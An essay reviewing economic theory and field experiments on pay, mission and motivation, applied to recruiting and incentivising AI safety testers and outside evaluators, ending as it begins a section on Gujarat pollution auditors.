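Wanting AI to be safe may not be enough to make someone a good match for an employer. One person may think careful companies should build the most advanced models before careless ones do, and another that nobody should build them yet. Both could be excellent evaluators, but the second might work harder at an outside evaluation organisation than at Anthropic. Besley and Ghatak see a practical benefit in having organisations with different missions, because each can attract people who share its aims.

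Their model also gives a reason to pay well. Suppose a profit-seeking company offers the well-matched worker a job worth 0.18 to them. The mission-driven employer must double its bonus from 0.15 to 0.30 to keep the worker. The chance of success rises to 60%, but the employer's net gain still falls from about 0.20 to 0.18. An employer of safety testers would probably do worse, because it can't observe success well enough to pay for it. It would have to match the outside offer with salary, which brings no extra effort in the model.

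Matching workers to a mission also makes an organisation vulnerable to changes in that mission. If the well-matched worker now values success at 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the bonus stays at 0.15, the chance of success falls from 45% to 25%. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why morale can collapse in a public agency when a new government redirects it. The effect can be much worse in the short run than in the long run, because people who dislike the new mission eventually leave and others who like it arrive. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees may help by assuring staff that the employer won't divert the mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this if employees believe that the founders won't overrule it.

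Committed staff can also hold back useful changes. A profit-seeking firm adopts any change that benefits its owners, but a mission-driven employer has to consider whether the change will discourage its workers. Evaluators who joined to study models closely might resent handing their transcripts to AI agents, even if the team could then test far more.

In the model, employers pay larger bonuses to poorly matched workers, who would do even less without them. Organisations that pay larger bonuses will therefore tend to have less productive workers, as in the example above, where the larger bonus went with the lower success rate. Anyone comparing employers could wrongly conclude that the bonuses caused the poor work.

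### What a reward reveals

Besley and Ghatak assume that pay does not affect a worker's motivation, so their model cannot explain crowding out, in which pay reduces motivation. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) shows how crowding out can happen even if workers are perfectly rational. An employer often knows more than a new worker about how unpleasant a task is, so the worker may take the offer of a reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant.

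Suppose a contractor has a 50% chance of completing a testing task and values success at 10. Without a bonus, the task is worth attempting if the effort costs less than 5. The employer knows the cost, but the contractor thinks it is equally likely to be 4 or 8, which averages 6. A bonus of 2 for success would raise the expected gain to 6, which would be just enough if the offer didn't change the contractor's estimate of the cost. But a contractor who reasons that the employer would offer a bonus only for unpleasant work will conclude that the cost is 8 and demand a bonus of 6. If the employer later withdraws the bonus, the contractor will stop because they now believe the cost is 8.

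A reward can also reveal distrust. An employer has more reason to offer a bonus if it expects the worker to be unenthusiastic or privately doubts the worker's ability, and the worker may infer this from the offer. In one version of the model, employers sometimes withhold a bonus from a weak worker to seem confident, so the absence of a bonus is not fully reassuring.

Rewards do this damage only if the employer knows something the worker does not and is more inclined to offer a reward when that information is discouraging. Otherwise a reward may do no harm to motivation or may even increase it. Bénabou and Tirole think the employer's advantage in knowledge is likely to matter more in new occupations than in standardised jobs. AI testing is a new occupation, so a recent graduate might infer more from a bonus for checking transcripts than an engineer who already knows the work from checking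 thousands of them.

In this model, a bonus increases effort while the employer pays it but does harm later. A guaranteed payment can raise a worker's confidence rather than lower it. An employer may pay a large fixed sum to show that it expects the worker to succeed, since it would be wasteful to pay so much to someone likely to fail. High salaries without bonuses could therefore encourage testers as well as attract them.

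*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) assumes that people do good deeds because they care about the cause, want any material reward, and want others to think them generous and not greedy. Paying for a good deed makes it a weaker sign of generosity, because the person may have done it for the money.

In the simplest case, observers give a good deed the following weight as evidence that someone cares about the cause:

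weight = 1 / (1 + r²s²)

Here r is the reward for each unit of the good deed, and s is how much people vary in their love of money relative to how much they vary in their concern for the cause. If s is 1, the weight is 1 when r is 0, 0.5 when r is 1, and 0.2 when r is 2.

If people care enough about their image, this loss can outweigh the attraction of the money. In one of Bénabou and Tirole's numerical examples, the average contribution is 48 with no reward and 41 with a reward of 5. It returns to 48 only when the reward reaches almost 13, so an employer in this position should offer either a large reward or none.

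The argument fits volunteers better than employees. A small payment might spoil a volunteer red-teamer's reputation for public spirit, but a red-teamer with a $350,000 salary has no such reputation to lose, since friends already know that the work pays well. But the model also applies to people's opinions of themselves, so a bonus for each finding might still take away some of the satisfaction for an employee who thinks "I'd do this anyway."

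Public praise has a similar weakness. Publishing a list of the best bug-finders gives people who care about their image a reason to contribute, but it also leads others to suspect them of wanting attention. Letting people give their reward to charity might make contributing a sign of good motives again, and Anthropic's donation match might do the same for employees who worry about looking greedy. Bénabou and Tirole caution that such options don't always work.

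### Who applies when pay rises

Pay also affects who applies. *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2007) models an employer that can't see how much applicants care about the job. A higher wage makes it more likely that someone suitable applies, but it lowers the average motivation of applicants. The employer also overpays anyone it hires who would have taken the job for less.

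Suppose four qualified testers see a job advertisement from a safety-minded employer. Each could earn $400,000 a year elsewhere, and each values the employer's mission at between zero and $200,000 a year, with every amount in that range equally likely. At a salary of $250,000, only those who value the mission at $150,000 or more will apply. There is a 32% chance that nobody applies, and the average applicant values the mission at $175,000. At $350,000, the chance that nobody applies falls below 1%, but the average applicant values the mission at only $125,000.

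The employer loses much less if it can tell which applicants are committed. A higher salary does not drive away the most committed applicant. An employer who could always pick that person would almost always fill the job, and would hire someone who values the mission at about $160,000 on average. Screening for motivation is therefore worth more to employers that pay well.

Delfgaauw and Dur find that the loss of motivation disappears if applicants can credibly show how much they care. But committed applicants have a reason to hide their enthusiasm, because an employer who notices it may offer them less. An employer can remove this risk by promising to pay at least a certain wage. Anthropic's refusal to negotiate may do the same, if the company ignores enthusiasm when it sets offers. Applicants would still need a way to show real commitment, which a coached interview answer may not provide.

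An employer could instead offer pay so low that only highly committed people apply, a policy that follows from an earlier model by the economists Handy and Katz. Delfgaauw and Dur object that the most committed person may never see the advertisement, in which case an employer that pays too little to interest anyone else will be unable to fill the job.

Competition further weakens the case for low pay. Delfgaauw and Dur assume that the employer offers something workers can't get elsewhere. But testers can choose among several employers with similar missions, so a low offer may send a committed tester to a rival.

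Employers also need skill, and Barigozzi and Raggi (2017) ask whether the higher wages that attract skilled workers also attract less motivated ones. Sometimes low wages attract workers who are both less skilled and less motivated. For example, a highly skilled engineer who can earn $500,000 elsewhere and values the mission at $120,000 will turn down a salary of $350,000, while a weaker engineer who can earn only $300,000 elsewhere and doesn't care about safety will accept it. Raising the salary to $400,000 would attract both, and a work test could then tell them apart.

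### Why an employer might want a biased inspector

Caring about the mission is different from wishing the inspected party well. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that some organisations should hire people who are biased against those they deal with. Patients usually want an accurate diagnosis, so a doctor who cares about them has a reason to work hard at one. People who have cheated on their taxes want to go undetected, so a hostile inspector has more reason to investigate carefully than a sympathetic one.

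In AI testing, the inspected party might be the product team that wants to release a model. Suppose that half of all models have a serious fault, and that hard work raises a tester's chance of reaching the right verdict from 60% to 90%. Compared with having a model held back, the team gains 10 when the tester clears a sound model and 14 when the tester clears a faulty one. Hard work then raises the team's expected gain by 3 on a sound model and lowers it by 4.2 on a faulty one. The team loses 0.6 on average, so a tester who likes the team has a reason to put in less effort.

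The conclusion reverses if the team expects to suffer for its mistakes. Suppose releasing a faulty model later costs the team 20 in lawsuits and repairs, leaving it with an overall loss of 6. Careful testing then benefits the team by an average of 2.4, so a friendly tester will work harder than a hostile one. But when the harm falls mostly on outsiders, a developer that wants accurate testing should prefer testers with little sympathy for the product team.

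Complaints strengthen the case for hostility. In Prendergast's 2004 draft, a shop assistant makes random errors in giving change. Customers complain when they get too little but may keep quiet when they get too much, so they gain from the assistant's carelessness. Similarly, a product team can contest a false alarm but has no reason to contest a clean report.

Hostile testers are less useful if they can exaggerate. The draft assumes that the employer can see whatever the inspector has found, so a biased inspector can put in more or less effort but can't invent evidence. That assumption is roughly true of a jailbreak, which a colleague can check by entering the same prompt, but less true of a judgement that a model seems inclined to deceive people.

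Employers can't count on the right people applying. Prendergast finds that when people's sympathies vary enough and employers can't observe them, a job tends to attract both the people the employer most wants and those it least wants, but not those in between. A testing team might attract determined fault-finders along with enthusiasts who want the next model released. In the same draft, Prendergast adds that stronger incentives make a given employee work harder but also attract people who do the job for the money, so average motivation can fall.

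Prendergast's advice is compatible with Besley and Ghatak's if the employer defines "mission" carefully. A tester should share the aim of finding dangerous faults. But if a company's mission includes building advanced AI, an interviewer who selects for enthusiasm about that mission may choose people who hope the model passes.

### Equity

Vesting gives employees a strong reason to stay. Someone promised $1 million in shares, vesting in equal parts over four years, gives up $750,000 by leaving after one year. This can preserve experience that a developer would struggle to replace. It also makes dismissal more costly for employees, which encourages them to work hard if managers reward honest work, but to keep quiet about problems if managers dislike bad news. Vesting can also keep people who have lost interest in the job and may no longer do the careful work that nobody measures.

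Shares also give evaluators a stake in the result. In Prendergast's model, inspectors differ in how much they care about the people they inspect, and owning shares in a developer is one way an evaluator might come to care about it. An evaluator who would rather not find a fault might stop searching a day earlier, without committing fraud.

Whether owning shares biases an evaluator toward silence or toward reporting depends on what they expect to happen to the share price. Suppose an evaluator who owns $4 million in shares suspects a fault. Reporting it would delay a release and lower the price by 1%, costing the evaluator $40,000. Staying silent may lead to a scandal later that lowers the price by 30%. If the chance of a scandal is 2%, the expected loss from silence is $24,000, so the evaluator is better off financially staying silent. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss rises to $60,000,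 which is more than the loss from reporting.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that workers take better care of an asset when they own it, which gives some support to paying evaluators in equity. A company's reputation for safety is such an asset, and an evaluator who must hold shares for years has a reason to protect it. But the share price reflects only harm that investors expect the company to pay for, and an evaluator who can sell soon may do so before a scandal. Longer holding periods would make early sales less of a problem, but the share price would still leave out harm that investors don't expect the company to pay for.

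A developer could retain evaluators about as well with cash that vests over time, which, unlike shares, would not rise in value when a model passes its tests. However, the offer might look poor beside a rival's shares. Outside evaluation organizations that have no shares to offer their staff avoid this bias towards passing models.

### Predictions that evidence can test

Comparing employers that happen to pay differently would be a poor test of these models. Besley and Ghatak expect larger bonuses where workers are badly matched, and Bénabou and Tirole expect them where tasks are unpleasant, so bonuses could accompany bad work without causing it. Better evidence would come from changing the pay or the mission for otherwise similar people. The models make these predictions:

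1. A bonus for counted findings will increase their number and reduce the quality of uncounted work. If both improve, the two kinds of work help each other.
2. A bonus will do more good among people who don't care about the mission than among those who do.
3. A higher advertised salary will bring more applicants and more skilled ones, but lower their average commitment. Employers who can recognise commitment will see little or no fall among the people they hire.
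4. When an employer changes its mission, staff who valued the old one will work less or leave, even if their pay stays the same. Performance will recover as the employer replaces them.
5. Withdrawing a bonus will leave people less willing to do the task than if they had never received one, especially if they were new to it.
6. Small payments to volunteers will reduce their contributions when they care a lot about their image, and large payments will increase them.
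7. Resignations will rise after employees' shares vest.
8. Given the same model and the same time, evaluators who expect to profit from a release will report fewer serious faults than evaluators with no stake in it. The difference will shrink if they must hold their shares long enough to suffer from a later scandal.

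## Field experiments on who applies and who stays

Economists have tested how pay and mission affect recruitment by varying the offer in real job advertisements. In Mexico, a higher wage attracted more able applicants who seemed about as committed to public service as those who applied at a lower wage. In Uganda, advertising higher earnings discouraged some of the most committed people from applying, and the people hired through those advertisements were more likely to quit. These jobs are very different from AI testing, but comparing the experiments helps to show when an employer can raise pay without recruiting less committed people.

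### Separating selection from effort

In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) measured the selection effect of performance pay separately from its effort effect. They studied the hiring of upper-primary teachers in six districts of Rwanda. They grouped the jobs into labour markets by district and subject, then randomly chose which markets would advertise a fixed wage and which would advertise performance pay. The performance pay used a "pay-for-percentile" scheme, which rewards teachers according to how their pupils rank against others who started at a similar level.

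After the new teachers started work, the researchers surprised them with a second draw, this time by school. Some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay, and some who had applied for performance pay received a fixed wage. The study ran in 164 schools between 2014 and 2017, according to IPA's *Is A Pay-For-Performance Model For Teachers Effective In Improving Educational Outcomes*.

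To see what the second draw adds, suppose a developer recruits testers in the same way, plants 100 faults in a model and counts how many the average tester catches.

| | Now paid a fixed salary | Now paid a bonus per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a fixed salary | 50 | 58 |
| Applied for a bonus | 46 | 54 |

Testers in the same row are the same kind of people, so the difference between them shows that paying a bonus makes testers catch eight more faults. Testers in the same column are on the same pay, so the difference between them shows that advertising a bonus attracts people who catch four fewer. Someone comparing an ordinary company that pays salaries with one that pays bonuses would see only the 50 and the 54, and might wrongly conclude that bonuses attract better testers.

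Leaver and colleagues found that performance pay in Rwanda raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations in the second year through teachers' effort, and by 0.20 when they included the effect of which teachers it attracted. An average pupil would move from the 50th percentile to about the 56th through effort alone, and to about the 58th with both effects. The teachers attracted by performance pay were therefore no worse than the others, and perhaps slightly better. But AI developers have no measure of a tester's care comparable to schools' tests of what pupils have learned.

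Researchers in Zambia and Uganda used a simpler version of the method. They advertised a job in different ways and then gave everyone they hired the same terms. If one group later did better work, it was probably because its advertisement had attracted different people.

### Who applies when the offer improves

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studies a 2011 recruitment drive by Mexico's federal government. The government wanted 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities, find out which public services were lacking and press for improvements. It offered 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, at 65 recruitment sites chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and asked about their personality and their interest in public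 service.

The higher wage attracted people with better prospects elsewhere. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. The number of applicants who had previously earned more than 5,500 pesos roughly doubled. The total number of applicants rose from about 18 to 23 per site, but this difference could have been due to chance.

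Applicants for the better-paid job also scored slightly higher than the other applicants on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. They were about as likely to have volunteered in the past year, but about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. In a hypothetical game, both groups gave a stranger about the same amount of money. These results are better evidence that the higher wage did no great harm to commitment than that it improved it.

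This seems to contradict the theoretical prediction that high pay attracts less motivated people. Dal Bó and colleagues show that the prediction can fail if the people most committed to public service also tend to be the most able. A higher wage then attracts applicants who are both more able and more committed, because it brings in people who had good reasons to work elsewhere.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Zambia that kept pay the same, left it off the recruitment posters, and varied the reason the posters gave for applying. The government was hiring two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities, mainly to visit households and refer people to clinics. In half of the 48 districts, chosen at random, the posters urged people to "boost your career" and listed more senior jobs they might later get, such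 as nurse. In the other half, the posters began "Want to serve your community?"

The researchers collected information on 1,585 people who came for interviews. Those who had seen the career posters had better school exam results, and 25% of them hoped for a more senior health job, compared with 19% of the others. On average, those who had seen the career posters were slightly less committed to their communities, though this difference could have been due to chance. It appeared only among the weaker candidates, and the strongest candidates in both groups were about equally committed.

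Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which ability and commitment are unrelated in the population. Very able people can earn more elsewhere, so they will apply for a modest government job only if they care about the work, while people with few alternatives may apply regardless. Better career prospects therefore bring in some less committed people of moderate ability, but the most able applicants are still likely to be committed.

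Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found a much larger loss of commitment in Uganda. BRAC, a development non-profit, was recruiting health promoters in 315 villages where it had not worked before. Promoters gave their neighbours basic health care and received no salary, but earned money by selling them household goods such as soap and oil. Existing promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise the highest, average or lowest earnings. It randomly chose which of these figures to advertise in each village.

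Higher advertised earnings attracted 36% more applicants, according to a BRAC University summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*. They also changed who applied. Deserranno's thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), contains an earlier version of the research and compares villages where people heard the highest earnings figure with villages where they heard the lowest. In the first group, people who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply, but those who had volunteered were 36% less likely to.

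The committed volunteers seem to have taken the high figure as a sign that the job did less good. Deserranno asked 6,844 people in other Ugandan villages about the job and found that those who heard the highest figure were 17% more likely to think that promoters worked mainly to earn money rather than to improve health. Bénabou and Tirole's model describes a similar inference, in which workers take a reward as a sign that a task is unpleasant.

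### Who gets hired, how they work and whether they stay

The people an employer hires differ from its average applicant because the employer selects among them. In Zambia, a panel of five people in each community chose the two assistants and gave the most weight to skill. Ranking among the top three candidates on exam results raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for ranking among the top three on commitment.

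The panels nevertheless hired equally committed people in both groups. Career and community recruits both averaged 2.55 on the researchers' scale of commitment, and the career recruits still had better exam results. Ashraf and colleagues then had a computer pick candidates at random from the same pools 1,000 times. In a typical draw, the career group scored 2.46 on commitment and the community group 2.54. The panels closed this gap by choosing mainly for skill, although they had made little effort to close it.

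All the recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. The researchers gave each of them 50 beans to divide among possible reasons for doing the job. Before the training, the career recruits put 38% more beans on career prospects than the community recruits did. Nearly two years later, the two groups divided their beans in much the same way.

The career recruits did better work. Over 18 months they made 94 more household visits each than the community recruits, who averaged 319, and they held nearly twice as many community meetings. Their visits were no shorter, they did not neglect women and children, and they reported working similar hours. The number of women giving birth in health centres rose by about 30% in their areas relative to the community recruits' areas. About 16% of young children in the career recruits' areas were underweight, compared with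 about 21% in the community recruits' areas, though this difference is less certain.

Community recruits might have worked less because they were unhappy to discover that the job was part of a career ladder. Ashraf and colleagues can't rule this out completely, but they think it is unlikely to explain much, since few of these recruits left during training and the gap in visits did not shrink over time.

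The Zambian government could not have got the same results by asking for better grades. The traits the researchers measured, including exam results, explained only 44% of the difference in visits, so the career posters must have attracted people with other useful qualities.

About 18% of each group stopped reporting visits after the first year. Recruits who left within a year had to repay the government for their training. Nobody could apply for a more senior job for two years, so an 18-month study could not show whether ambitious recruits would leave sooner for promotion. By 2019, however, only 5 of the original 307 assistants had applied for the training they would need to move up.

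In Uganda, BRAC tried harder to choose committed people, and its guidelines favoured educated candidates who valued the job's effect on the community. But it could not choose committed people who had never applied. When Deserranno invited the new recruits to make a private donation to a health charity, those who had heard the highest earnings figure gave 55% less than those who had heard the lowest.

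Over two years, 27% of the Ugandan promoters quit. Compared with those who had heard the lowest figure, the rate was 14 percentage points higher among those who had heard the highest and 8 points higher among those who had heard the average. More generous recruits stayed longer and did more work in their first year, measured by household visits, checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and profits from sales.

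Some of those who quit may have been disappointed. Promoters in all the villages worked on the same terms, so people who had heard the highest figure usually earned less than they expected. When Deserranno compared recruits with similar commitment, the effect of advertised earnings on quitting fell by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. That would still leave a gap in quitting of about 8 points between people who heard the highest figure and those who heard the lowest, which disappointment might explain. An employer that actually paid the higher amount might lose fewer people.

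The Mexican experiment shows whether people took the job, but it contains no evidence on their later work or retention. The government offered positions at random to applicants who had passed the reasoning test, and 43% of those chosen for the lower wage accepted. The higher wage raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Few people refused outright at either wage. Most of the difference came from candidates whom recruiters could not reach three or four weeks after the exam, perhaps because those candidates had found other work.

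Higher pay also made up for distance from home. Of the candidates recruiters reached, about 80% accepted a job within 100 kilometres of home at either wage. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, 25% accepted at the lower wage and about 80% at the higher one.

Dal Bó and colleagues combine these results to estimate how many more people an employer can hire by paying more. A 33% wage increase brought 26% more applicants and raised the share of offers that led to a hire by 35%. Multiplying the two (1.26 × 1.35) gives about 71% more hires, or roughly 2.15% more for each 1% increase in pay. The estimate is uncertain because the increase in applicants could have been due to chance.

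Changing the recruitment message doesn't always make a difference. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on community animal health workers, reports that community monitoring and financial incentives improved their work, while changes to recruitment had little effect.

### Advertising a social purpose

Employers can also advertise their social impact without changing the job or the pay. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, tested this with more than 1,100 job seekers. When a firm described its work as socially oriented, it attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36%. The people it attracted were more productive and did better work. They also placed a higher value on their free time, so the firm might have to pay them more for extra hours.

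A social message and a higher wage each helped more when the firm used both. This is encouraging for AI developers that already offer both, and suggests that an employer should not treat a strong mission as a reason to cut pay.

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether workers would accept less pay from a socially responsible employer, using experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Elance, two online markets where people compete for short jobs. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for less, and the best performers gave up the most pay. Burbano also found, in a draft (2014), that workers who received such a message were more likely to do extra work for free.

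Giving up a little money on an afternoon's task is easier than accepting a lower salary for years. The workers also compared an employer that mentioned social responsibility with others that mostly did not, whereas AI safety testers can choose among several employers with similar missions.

A social message can also make behaviour worse. List and Momeni (2020), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them cheated or shirked when given such a message. An employer can't assume that a message that attracts good applicants will also make its staff careful.

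### Why the results conflict

The experiments in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda all made a job more attractive to people who wanted money or advancement. They differed in the starting level of pay, the qualities that were scarce and the way employers chose among applicants.

| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Wage | Career or community message | Advertised earnings |
| Pay | About the 65th or 80th percentile of local wages | The same for all recruits | No salary, only profit from sales |
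| Applicants' ability | Higher | Higher | No difference in education |
| Applicants' commitment | Little change, or higher | Perhaps lower among weaker candidates | Lower |
| Choice of recruits | Lottery among those who passed a reasoning test | Panels that mainly favoured skill | BRAC, which favoured education and commitment |
| Recruits' later work | No data | Better | Worse |

A job with no salary mostly appeals to people who want to do the work for its own sake or for the good it does, so advertising higher earnings brings in new applicants who want the money. In Mexico, even the lower wage was more than most locals earned, so plenty of applicants must already have wanted the job for the money. Raising the wage mainly brought in people with better alternatives.

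A higher offer also helps more where the job requires ability and people vary widely in it. Only about 4% of adults in the Zambian districts had the school qualifications to apply, and applicants' exam results varied widely. In Uganda, the higher figure reduced commitment and brought BRAC little extra skill. Applicants' education and income were similar whichever figure they had heard. Deserranno suggests that people in these villages may have differed too little in ability for higher earnings to attract better candidates.

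Screening can undo a fall in applicants' average commitment, but only if enough committed people still apply. The Zambian panels had about five candidates to interview for each position, and the most skilled of them were also committed. BRAC hired one promoter per village from a small group of women who already belonged to its microfinance programme. If the most committed woman in the group decided that the job was really about selling soap, BRAC had no similarly committed candidate to replace her.

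Familiarity with the job matters too. BRAC was new to these villages, so people had to guess what its promoters did. Deserranno expects that when people already know the job and the employer, higher pay will attract more of them without putting off the committed ones. The Zambian job was also new, but the career posters advertised a future in the national health service, which applicants were unlikely to mistake for a private business.

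The findings may conflict partly because researchers measured commitment differently. In Mexico, applicants filled in a questionnaire and may have thought their answers would affect their chances of getting the job. In Uganda, recruits decided how much of their own money to give away. If Dal Bó and colleagues had looked only at charity work, they might have reported that higher wages attracted less public-spirited people.

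### What carries over to AI safety testers

The closest match to the participants in the Uganda experiment is probably the volunteer red-teamer who attacks chatbots at a weekend event. A prominent cash prize might convince some volunteers that the event was mainly free labour for a company. An engineer who sees Anthropic's advertised salary rise from $320,000 to $400,000 is much less likely to change their mind about what the job involves, since both figures are high and the company is well known. A new non-profit could have more trouble with how applicants see the job if it offered $800,000 before they knew what it did.

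METR is short of people who meet its standards, so skilled testing looks more like the Zambian case, where the gain in ability was worth having. Ashraf and colleagues expect similar results in other settings if applicants know that the job does good, the employer can recognise ability, and able people can earn more for their ability elsewhere. Safety testing mostly meets the first two conditions, because applicants know what the work is for and a coding test or two-day trial shows a good deal about their skill.

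Employers differ on the third condition. Suppose an excellent researcher could earn $700,000 at a company that does no safety work. If METR offers $500,000, the researcher would give up $200,000 a year, so an application is good evidence that they value the mission or something else about METR. If Anthropic offers $850,000, the researcher would gain $150,000 a year, so an application reveals very little about their motives. METR may therefore be able to hire mainly for skill and still get commitment, as the Zambian panels did, while Anthropic has more need of its culture interview.

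Testers also have far more alternatives than the people in these experiments. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and just over half of the qualified Zambians were out of work or working unpaid. Dal Bó and colleagues warn that a higher wage may attract fewer extra people than they estimated if competing employers raise their pay too. If METR, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered 33% more, they would hire more testers in total only by attracting engineers from outside AI safety, much as the Mexican government attracted people who had held better-paid jobs.

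The Mexican results suggest that higher pay could help employers keep candidates while they wait to be hired. Employers there lost many candidates in only a few weeks, and a tester with several offers is unlikely to wait longer. Higher pay could also help fill jobs that require people to move, such as METR's office-based jobs in Berkeley, though someone with a good remote offer may need a larger increase than a Mexican applicant did.

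Advertising career prospects could create a problem in AI testing that it did not create in Zambia. A health assistant's next job would probably be in the same ministry. An ambitious tester at an outside evaluator may hope for a job at one of the developers whose models they test, and so have a reason to avoid offending that developer. An evaluator that wanted ambitious people would do better to advertise its own senior jobs or a path into government.

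Promoting equity to applicants carries a similar risk to advertising the highest earnings figure, as BRAC did in Uganda. A recruiter who talks about how rich earlier employees became will attract people who expect the same, and they may leave if the share price falls or stops rising. Someone who joined mainly for the mission would have less reason to be disappointed. The Ugandan results can't show how large this effect would be among testers, whose salaries would be high even without gains on their shares.

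A developer could run a similar experiment, but it would need to hire a lot of people. If 20% of one group of testers left within two years and 34% of the other did, a gap as large as the one in Uganda, the developer would need about 160 hires in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Axios counted only 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent catastrophic misuse. Studying applicants would be much easier, since far more people apply than get hired. A developer could send two versions of an advertisement to randomly chosen engineers, give everyone who applied the same work test, and see which version's applicants caught more planted faults.

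## Experiments on how pay and mission change effort once people are hired

People who enjoy a task tend to do it better, and enjoyment is more closely linked to the quality of their work than to the amount. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples totaling 212,468 people, from four decades of research in schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. After correcting for imprecise measurement, they estimated that intrinsic motivation has a correlation of 0.35 with the quality of work and 0.26 with its quantity. Even the larger correlation is modest, since if motivation and quality both follow a bell curve, about 61% of people with above-average motivation do above-average work, compared with 50% if there were no link.

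Cerasoli and colleagues then added estimates from an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives to compare how well intrinsic motivation and incentives each predict performance when the other is held constant. For quality, the weight was 0.35 for intrinsic motivation and 0.06 for incentives. For quantity, incentives were the better predictor, at 0.33 against 0.24. They classified the number of errors a person detects as quantity, so the number of faults a red-teamer finds would count as quantity too. A bonus might well raise that number, but the care that goes into a search is closer to quality.

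Most of this evidence is correlational, and only five of the studies changed people's intrinsic motivation in an experiment. In the others, people may have enjoyed the task because they were good at it. Schools supplied 125 of the samples, and one of those contains more than half of all the participants. The estimates also concern enjoyment of a task, not commitment to a mission.

### Mission sessions and bonuses in Pakistan

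Ashraf and colleagues found that the career posters in Zambia improved the work by changing who applied. *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2025) instead compared mission and money among people who already had the job. Its subjects were the 710 community health workers in Pakistan's Haripur district, who earn a fixed salary, roughly the minimum wage, for visiting every household in their area each month. All are women with permanent public jobs, and they had served 15 years on average. Managers do not monitor the visits, and before the experiment the workers reached only 37% of households in a month.

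Khan randomly divided the workers into groups. Some attended three monthly sessions about the mission, each lasting two to four hours. They wrote down what they thought the mission was, watched a video in which the district health officer explained that no mother or child should go without basic care, and discussed what this meant for their own work. Others could earn 25 rupees for each household they visited beyond their usual number, up to 500 rupees a month (about $3.50, or 2.9% of their salary). Some got both the sessions and the bonus, and a control group got neither. The mission sessions also included a refresher course in practical skills, so Khan gave one more group the course alone.

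Every month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area whether she had visited and what she had done. Khan used these answers to calculate the bonus, so a worker could not earn it by inventing visits. The figures in the table are the control group's results plus Khan's estimated effects.

| | Control | Mission sessions | Bonus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households visited in a month | 35.3% | 41.0% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
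| Visits to pregnant women that included a pregnancy check | 35.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Visits that included tuberculosis screening | 36.0% | 41.0% | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| Households visited in the month after the scheme ended | 29.8% | 34.9% | 32.7% | 31.9% |

The bonus led to more visits than the mission sessions did, but only the sessions made each visit clearly more thorough. The refresher course alone had no significant effect on visits, so the improvement did not come from skills training. Peer pressure does not explain the improvement either, because workers who met a facilitator one-on-one improved as much as those who met in groups.

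Workers with the bonus also did more of the unrewarded tasks, because they made more visits and did as much on each visit as before. Across all households, including those not visited, the bonus raised an index of these tasks by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the mission sessions, according to Khan's appendix. Workers with the bonus worked about 15 minutes longer each day and did not shorten their visits. In the two-task model, a bonus reduces unrewarded work when the two kinds of work compete, but here the rewarded visits created opportunities to do the unrewarded tasks.

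A developer that paid testers for each completed test might similarly get more tests of ordinary quality. This would help if many of its products were untested, but much less if it needed a deep search of one powerful model, where the extra thoroughness from the mission sessions would matter more.

Combining the mission sessions with the bonus brought fewer visits than the bonus alone. Khan suggests that workers who had attended the sessions put effort into unrewarded tasks and passed up some of the bonus money. They also travelled further to reach households at the edge of their area. These workers did a better job of the visits they made, but an employer that counted only visits would have concluded that the sessions made the bonus less effective.

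The workers' efforts seem to have improved children's health. In the control group, 29% of households with children reported a recent case of diarrhoea, compared with 7 to 10 percentage points fewer in the groups whose workers received the sessions, the bonus or both. Khan considers this result only suggestive. Timely vaccination rose clearly only among children whose health worker had received both the sessions and the bonus. The sessions alone probably raised it too, but the evidence for this is less certain.

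Even the best group missed more than half of its households. The health department had not emphasised its mission in everyday work, so the three sessions may have reminded workers of something they had stopped thinking about. Anthropic asks applicants about its mission before hiring them, so another video from the chief executive would probably have less effect there. The bonus was also small, at 2.9% of salary, which is about $770 a month for someone earning $320,000 a year. A much larger bonus might have produced more visits, or tempted workers to rush them.

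### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

Health workers have little reason to lie about a household's health, but an outside evaluator's unfavorable report may displease the company that pays for it. The closest experiment on this problem, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, such plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator.

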